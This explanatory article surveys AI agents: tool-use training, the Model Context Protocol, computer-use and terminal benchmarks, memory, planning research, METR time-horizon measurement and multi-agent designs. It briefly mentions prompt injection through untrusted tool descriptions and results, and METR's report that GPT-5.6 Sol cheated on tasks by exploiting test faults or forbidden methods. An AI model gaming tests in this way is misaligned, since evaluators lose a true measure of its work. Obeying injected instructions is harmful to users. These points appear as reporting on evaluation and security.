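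Developers now typically train models on complete agent runs. They start with examples of well-formed calls, then use reinforcement learning in environments with working tools. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had trained its o3 model this way to reason about when to use a tool, as well as how. The Chinese company Moonshot AI said it created practice material for its Kimi K2 model by collecting more than 3,000 real tools, inventing over 20,000 more, and using simulated users to set tasks. Developers usually exclude the text that tools return from the training update, so the model learns to write better calls rather than to imitate search results.

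With "native" tool use, a current model can reason, call a tool, reason about the result and call another tool without an example in the prompt. The steps come in the same order as in ReAct, but the model learned this pattern in training rather than from examples in the prompt.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers still have to connect tools to the ag

programs that use them. If ten programs each need a separate connector to each of twenty services, developers have to write 200 connectors. With a common standard, they need only 30 pieces of software, one for each program and each service. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google soon followed. In December 2025, Anthropic gave it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, which maintains open-source software.

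An MCP server is a small program that gives agents access to a service such as a calendar or a company database. When an agent connects, its harness requests the server's list of tools and puts their names, descriptions and input formats into the model's context. When the model writes a tool call, the harness sends it to the right server in a standard message and adds the reply to the context. Servers can also provide data, such as files, and ready-made prompts. A separate protocol, A2A, handles messages between agents.

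Two hundred tool descriptions of 300 tokens each take up 60,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything, and similar descriptions make the model more likely to choose the wrong tool. Some harnesses therefore let the model search for tools and load only those it needs. Tool descriptions and results from an untrusted server also become part of the model's input, so they can carry prompt injections.

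### Running code as a general tool

Suppose an agent has to add up 400 invoices by month. With a tool that opens one invoice at a time, it must make 400 calls, and the text of every invoice goes into its context. If it can run code, it can write a short script that opens all the files and prints the twelve monthly totals. The script also does the arithmetic exactly. In November 2025, Anthropic described a similar case where writing code to call MCP tools reduced the text the model had to process from 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

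Code can also use loops, conditions and stored results to combine tools in ways that their makers never planned. In 2024 Xingyao Wang and colleagues tested 17 language models acting either through Python or through calls in a fixed format, and found success rates up to 20% higher with Python. But a mistake in a script affects everything the script processes. If it misreads one supplier's date format, the monthly totals can be wrong without any error message, and the model won't have seen the invoices that would have revealed the problem.

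### Using a screen like a person

Many programs have no MCP server and cannot be controlled by code. For these, the harness can give the model a screenshot. The model writes an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, some text to type or a keyboard shortcut. The harness performs the action and returns a new screenshot, so the loop is the same as before except that the results are images.

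Computer use worked badly at first. When Anthropic released a test version in October 2024, its model completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark on which people scored about 72%. Agents were also slow. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that planning and reflection, the steps that called a language model, took 75% to 94% of an agent's total time. Developers have since built computer use into their general models, including GPT-5.4, as NDTV reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 With Native Computer-Use Capabilities*. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could move through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed", according to Fortune (2026).

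The original OSWorld, whose typical task took a person about two minutes, became too easy to separate the best models. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) replaced it with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, use an old-fashioned claims website, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

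### Scores in late 2026

OSWorld 2.0 measures both the share of tasks an agent completes and a partial score, which is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. Epoch AI explains that a task has about 27 checkpoints and counts as complete only if the agent passes all of them. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time, independently of the others, its partial score would be 95% but it would complete only 25% of tasks. Real failures cluster in the harder tasks, which narrows the gap between the two scores. In June 2026 the best system that XLANG Lab tested, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of tasks.

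The computer-use scores OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their newer models are partial scores. The table's first two columns come from Anthropic's November page for Claude Fable 5.2, and the third comes from OpenAI's September announcement.

| Model | OSWorld 2.1, partial score | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 74.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 58.7% | – |
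| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 52.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% | 64.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 68.1% | 57.9% |

OSWorld 2.1 is a revised test, so its scores can't be compared directly with those from June. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0 and 79.5% on the offline part of 2.1. But agents improved quickly during the summer even on the older version. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

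In the terminal tests, agents work by typing commands. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, describes 89 tasks, each with its own computer environment, a solution written by a person and programs that check the result. The benchmark's makers replace tasks as models master them. Version 3.0 had 74 tasks, on which the best models scored about 34%. For version 4.0, the makers removed 8 tasks, repaired 19 and set a time limit of eight hours for each task. The same model, Claude Fable 5, scored 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0, so a higher score on a newer version doesn't always mean that models have improved.

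GPT-6.2 Astra, released after these tables, scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Its score is about 77%, ahead of Fable 5.2, if the gain is added to the 68.1% in Anthropic's table, or about 74%, slightly behind Fable 5.2, if it is added to the 64.6% that OpenAI published in September. OpenAI says the result is a new high, which fits the 77% figure better.

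*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam as more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, in which agents operate real software through both the screen and the terminal. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5.2 points, which puts it at about 64.5%.

Safeguards complicate some comparisons because Anthropic's systems pass certain requests about biology and computer security to a less capable model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scores 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 if tasks finished with the less capable model's help count as successes, and 79.0% if they count as failures.

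### Memory

XLANG Lab found that agents failed mostly because they forgot conditions the user had set, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. They seldom failed at clicking or coding. Forgetting conditions and missing messages are failures to keep track of information, which a larger context window only partly fixes. Models have become much better at finding things in a long text. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of picking out the right one of eight similar items in up to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an agent can fill even a window of that size, and finding a fact when a question asks for it is easier than remembering without a prompt that the fact matters.

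When the context window is full, some information must be dropped, and each kind of memory loses something different. A summary keeps what looked important when the model wrote it. Suppose a user tells an agent in the morning not to email any customer before Friday. By the afternoon the agent has drafted 60 emails, and its summary lists the drafts and the customers but omits the ban. The agent may then send the emails early, because the next window doesn't contain the instruction to wait. Losses also accumulate when each summary draws on earlier ones. If each summary keeps 90% of the facts that still matter, about 59% remain after five summaries. A harness can prevent the worst losses by copying the user's standing instructions word for word into every new window.

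Notes in a file don't change, so they avoid this gradual loss. But they contain only what the agent thought worth writing down, and they can preserve mistakes. An agent that guesses a payment service is broken may note "payment service broken" and later treat the guess as a fact, because the text that showed its uncertainty is gone. Files the agent produces as part of its work, such as a half-finished program, record exactly what it has done, but usually not why or what else it tried.

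OpenAI introduced a searchable record of earlier windows with GPT-6 Astra. The record keeps the original text, but the agent has to decide to search it. In the email example, one search for the user's instructions would find the ban, but nothing in the new window suggests there is anything to look for.

### Can language models plan?

Planning, in the technical sense, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. A standard test is Blocksworld, in which the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. For decades, programs called classical planners have solved such problems by systematic search.

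Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made the best-known case that language models do not plan. One of his arguments rests on the fact that a language model uses about the same amount of computation for each token, even though planning problems vary enormously in difficulty. He argued that the model therefore can't be searching for a solution and must be producing something that resembles plans in its training data.

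An experiment by Kambhampati's group supported this. GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of small Blocksworld problems. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names but kept the logic the same, it solved only a few percent, although such a change doesn't affect a classical planner. The group also found that models were poor at judging their own plans, so asking them to check their work helped little. When an outside program checked each plan and reported the errors, GPT-4 solved up to 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed using language models to suggest plans and reliable outside programs to check them.

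Reasoning models weaken the argument about computation, since they can generate more tokens for harder problems. In September 2024 Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's o1-preview and found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On problems that needed at least 20 moves, it solved only about 24%. The group called this real progress, but noted that the model was expensive and did not guarantee correct plans.

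Kambhampati also doubts that the written steps are reasoning in any ordinary sense. In a 2025 experiment, his group trained small models on mazes paired with worked steps from different mazes. These models did about as well as models trained on the correct steps. Extra tokens can evidently help even when their content makes no sense, though results from small models trained only on mazes may not generalize to large ones.

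*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple in June 2025, drew far more public attention. It tested models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest versions, reasoning models did better on moderately difficult ones, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest. Near the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

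Critics attacked the design of the test. The best-known reply came from Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as a co-author and later said the paper had begun as a joke and contained errors. Two of its points are still correct. Apple's river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers with a boat that holds three, yet Apple counted the models' answers to these versions as failures. Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens was also too low for listing every move in the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. A puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so at about ten tokens a move, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens.

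The token limit doesn't explain every failure, because the models were already failing at around ten disks, where listing the moves takes only about 10,000 tokens. But writing out the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks tests accuracy as much as planning. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete only 36% of attempts without an error. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain reran parts of the study and found evidence for both sides. Models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

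Tools make that failure easy to avoid. Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they wrote one without difficulty, though they may have only had to remember the solution, which appears in many textbooks. In July 2025, Zhao Song and colleagues tested tools on the Apple puzzles and found that reasoning models beat ordinary models at every level of difficulty when both had tools.

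*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides much stronger evidence. It used 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Models got no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the best classical planner, given 30 minutes per problem, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 had solved none.

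Corrêa and colleagues also repeated Kambhampati's test by replacing every name with a random string. GPT-5's score fell to 152 solved problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains, so memory may have helped there. In the four it never recognised, it solved almost as many problems as before.

The claim that language models cannot plan is out of date for problems of this kind. Kambhampati's points about computation and guarantees still hold. Classical planners often solve these problems within seconds on one processor, whereas the models need large clusters of specialised chips. The models' performance also remains uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, about half as many as the best classical planner. Classical planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest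 plan.

How well a model plans also depends on its harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player must discover. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test developer's standard harness, but 99.9% with an adapter for the model provider's own interface.

Coding agents already work much as Kambhampati recommended, because the model proposes a change and tests check it. Office work rarely comes with such a checker, so the agent has to look for its own mistakes. In the OSWorld 2.0 runs of June 2026, XLANG Lab found that agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing errors.

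## How long a task an agent can finish

An agent that rarely checks for its own mistakes can still do well on a short task, because it has few chances to make one. On longer tasks errors compound, as they did for AutoGPT. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps, that is about 37% when p is 99% and about 90% when p is 99.9%.

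An agent that goes wrong in 1% of steps has about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task. If it makes just as many mistakes but catches and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and its chance of finishing rises to about 90%. The task it has an even chance of completing grows from 69 steps to 693. This is only a rough guide to real work, where steps differ in difficulty and errors aren't independent. For example, an agent that misreads the request at the start may carry out the next 99 steps perfectly and still fail.

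### Measuring tasks in human time

Agents divide work into steps differently, so counting steps is a poor way to compare them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. METR then runs an agent six times on each task, checks the runs for reward hacking and fits a curve to the results:

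Success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a technical note on its methods, METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean two hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR times are new to the project, and somebody who knows the code could be much quicker. Nor can a developer create a thousand-hour task by lining up a thousand one-hour maths problems. METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share the work.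 (Whether a group of agents can finish longer tasks than one agent is a separate matter.)

### A half-life for agents

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a simple model could explain METR's results. In this model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Statisticians call this chance a hazard rate. If it is constant, the success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model applies the earlier calculation for steps to minutes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that it explained METR's early data well.

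The model also predicts that every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, since solving 2^(−t/h) = 0.8 gives t ≈ 0.32h. This is easy to test. A LessWrong post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collects METR's figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The table adds METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant | 80% horizon from METR | Ratio of METR's figures |
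|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its earlier results. Mistakes of this kind tend to flatten the curve, so the table may exaggerate the gaps somewhat. But the gap for Opus 4.6 is more than four times what a constant hazard predicts, and Ord has abandoned the constant-hazard model. According to Zhao, Ord concluded in 2026 that the hazard declines as a task goes on. That is plausible if the riskiest steps come early, when an agent has to understand the request and choose an approach.

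Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. The hazard is constant within each task, but the 50% horizon for the whole set is about 3 hours and the 80% horizon is about 40 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.22, the same as o3's.

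Tasks that take people equally long differ in difficulty for a model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) also acknowledges that the curve it fits to success rates has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon even if it has become no worse at short ones.

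Repeated runs can separate the two explanations, because a task's difficulty is the same in every run. Under Zhao's assumptions, a constant hazard would make the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four exactly four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which found it was only about 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this implies that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

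This reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own. Zhao tested the assumption with two openly available models, in four experiments on a task whose steps a program could check. Doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy on the shared steps every time. Early steps apparently become harder when the task is longer, at least for these models, so the dispute about rising and falling hazards remains open. The safer conclusion for users is that an agent's 50% horizon isn't a measure of how long a task it can do dependably.

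### From four minutes to a work week

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40. Within weeks METR had tested Opus 4.6, and its corrected estimate of the model's horizon was about 12 hours.

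The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, attributes its width partly to the shortage of very long tasks. METR had expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, but noted in March that none was longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). Many of the long tasks also had no reliable timing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more and reports that people had been timed on only five of them. In May METR began warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

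METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that METR expects to take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, progress has already reached the upper end of Cotra's forecast. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase per year.

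The new tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but most human completion times are still uncertain estimates. The horizon also depends on what counts as a success. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating (exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids) at a higher rate than in any public model it had run with the same basic harness. METR (2026) warned that the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs with cheating.

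### Judgement and slow feedback

METR's original tasks have clear instructions, and a program can score the result. Reinforcement learning also works best under those conditions, so models are probably weaker on tasks where nobody can check an answer quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

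For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model from a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". The update has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to tell how quickly models are improving at them.

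METR has also used small sets of difficult tasks to assess individual models. Its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 used five, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a task that involved rating a set of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Five tasks can reveal a lot about a model's strengths, but they are too few to estimate its time horizon precisely.

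Internal data from AI companies suggest that agents do much worse on ordinary work than on tests. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to calculate that the 80% horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

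Those ratios should be read with caution because Naam compared the companies' figures with horizons inferred from the models' scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, not with METR measurements of the same models. Employees may also have set some tasks that no model or person could do, an objection that Naam addresses. Still, the direction of the difference agrees with OpenAI's account and with Epoch's finding that no model it tested met its standard for an employee. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

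### How far to trust the scale

The horizon plot assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 models. They replaced the straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a curve whose shape they estimated from the data. Their fuller model also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and related tasks to share some of that difference.

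The curve was close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was not much harder for the models than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon required far less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did.

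This undermines the idea that every past doubling represents equal progress, especially around the time of GPT-4. It doesn't show that progress is slowing now, because the leading models passed 30 minutes long ago. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially. Their result suggests that the scale could have another flat or steep stretch among very long tasks, where METR has little data.

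METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, even when only a few people completed the task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the time horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

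The trend survives errors that distort the individual values. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time between doublings would stay the same. An error that varies with task length is more serious. For example, METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

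A stable estimate of past growth is also a weak basis for forecasts. According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models of growth fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. According to the same analysis, METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

### GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning

All of these horizons are for agents that can write out their reasoning and use tools. Researchers also tested GPT-6 Astra on benchmarks where it had to answer immediately, so any reasoning had to happen inside the model's layers. They wanted to know how much it could do without leaving a chain of thought for people to read.

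The model scored too high for its horizon to be measured precisely, with at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks. A curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to beyond the range of the tests. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that the model would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

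The imaginary failures account for most of the drop from 2.5 hours, and one critic doubted that the model would fail every real task of two to four hours. The horizon also varies by subject. It was about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, but a couple of hours for using an agent's actions to judge whether it was misbehaving. Even the higher estimates are far below a work week. The two test suites contain different tasks, so the ratio of their horizons wouldn't reliably measure how much written reasoning helps.

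Extra tokens helped in some cases even when they contained no reasoning. On competition mathematics, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 77% to nearly 90% when the researchers added 500 tokens of simple counting to the question. They saw much smaller gains, or none, on the other benchmarks they tried.

### Reliability and peak ability

A model that completes a task once may not complete it every time, but a second attempt often ends the same way as the first. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs of the same model on the same METR task. Zhao reports that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted if the runs were independent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the particular task.

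The mixed cases still matter to a user who needs an agent to work every time. If Merlet Echavarría's average applies, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks of only about 5 hours.

High reliability is also harder to measure. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extrapolating from the 50% horizon doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate depends on the assumed curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes under a constant hazard, but about 9 minutes under METR's curve with the steepness implied by GPT-5's two horizons.

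When a program can check the result, a user can make up for some of an agent's unreliability by running it several times and keeping a run that passes. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 94% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third and has an even chance on the rest, which is roughly what METR found with GPT-5. Its success rate on a single try would still be 50%, but four attempts would raise it to only 65%. Without a way to check the results, the user might not get even that benefit, because someone would have to work out which of the four answers was right.

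## Dividing work among several agents

The simplest way to use several agents on one task is to run the same agent several times and keep an attempt that passes a check. Developers can also give each agent a different part of the job, or let the agents read and criticise one another's work. A group can work on many parts at once and hold more text than fits in one context window, but it uses tokens on messages, and agents don't learn what the others leave out of those messages.

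### Four arrangements

In independent parallel runs, the agents receive the same task or separate pieces of it and never communicate. A program or a final model call collects the results. This works well for jobs that split into independent pieces, such as translating 50 letters, and for jobs where a check can pick out the good attempts. It works badly when the pieces depend on one another. For example, two agents that each write half of a program may assume different date formats.

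An orchestrator splits the task, writes instructions for each subagent and combines their reports. The subagents communicate only with the orchestrator, so n subagents need n links. The main advantage is that each subagent has its own context window, which also leaves less history to resend. For a job of 100 rounds that each add 1,000 tokens, splitting the rounds evenly among five subagents cuts the total tokens sent from about 5 million to about 1 million. But the orchestrator has to anticipate what information each subagent will need, and it receives only what they report.

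In voting and debate, all the agents answer the same question. A vote needs no messages between agents, because software counts the answers. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, so the extra agents add cost without improving accuracy.

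In a debate, the agents also read one another's answers and reasons before giving a final answer. One agent can point out a mistake the others missed, but the others can also talk a correct agent out of its answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view. Andries Smit and colleagues found in 2023 that debate did not reliably beat asking one model several times and taking the most common answer.

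Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of how well groups of agents share information. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while the facts split among them, each known to only one agent, favoured the better one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of cases, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models tested. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

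A swarm of peers has no fixed hierarchy. Its agents share a folder or a forum, choose their own work and can message any other agent. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for 10 agents and 990 for 45 agents. A forum replaces private messages with public ones, but reading them still takes tokens. If each of 45 agents posts one 200-token update and reads everyone else's, the group reads about 400,000 tokens in total. A swarm makes sense when nobody can tell in advance how to split the job. It tends to go wrong when many agents have to change the same thing at once.

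### Single agents against groups

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes an orchestrator that plans a search, sends subagents to research different aspects of it and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

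The group also used far more tokens, so the 90.2% improvement does not measure the benefit of dividing a fixed amount of work. In Anthropic's data, single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a group used almost 4 times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve a problem. This is useful because a single agent would have to fit all those tokens into one context window.

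The agents also needed specific instructions. Early versions of the system launched 50 subagents for simple questions. When the orchestrator wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then taught the orchestrator to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and clear boundaries. It also set rough limits: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

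In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in tokens by giving single agents and groups the same total reasoning budget. Tools and prompts were also the same. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents, an orchestrator with subagents, debating peers, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's subagents could also contact one another. The table shows changes relative to the single agent, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% appears as +80.8%.

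| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, orchestrator | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, peers | −35%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, peers | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, orchestrator |
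| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all benchmarks and arrangements, but the results differed greatly between kinds of task. In the finance test, one subagent could read company filings while another studied news and a third assessed the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrator gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate subagents, although the first two jobs took almost no work.

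Messages used up much of the budget. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, orchestrated groups 27.7 and hybrid groups 44.3. The budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, which is very small by 2026 standards, so each member of a group had very little left for reasoning. Kim and colleagues therefore tested groups that had to share a small budget, while Anthropic tested a group with a larger one. Anthropic's result is more relevant to a user who can use more tokens, and Kim and colleagues' result is more relevant to a user with a fixed budget.

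The independent agents' poor scores are weak evidence about running an agent several times and picking the best attempt, because the software only joined their answers together, without comparing them or taking a vote. The paper's error amplification figures, 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for orchestrated groups, are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Actual failure rates differed much less, at 53.4% for single agents and 63.0% for independent groups, a factor of about 1.2.

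The finding Kim and colleagues consider best supported is that the better a single agent does alone, the less a group helps, with little or no gain once the single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is a loose rule, since agents working as peers helped slightly on Workbench, where the single agent scored 62.9%, and no group helped much on Terminal-Bench, where it scored 34.4%. It is still a good reason to try one agent first. They also found that larger groups aren't always better, since groups of seven did best when they tested up to nine agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

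*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar number for building web applications, where token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents. But total use kept rising with every agent added, and an agent with less to do naturally uses fewer tokens. The result concerns token use and doesn't show that eight agents built the best software.

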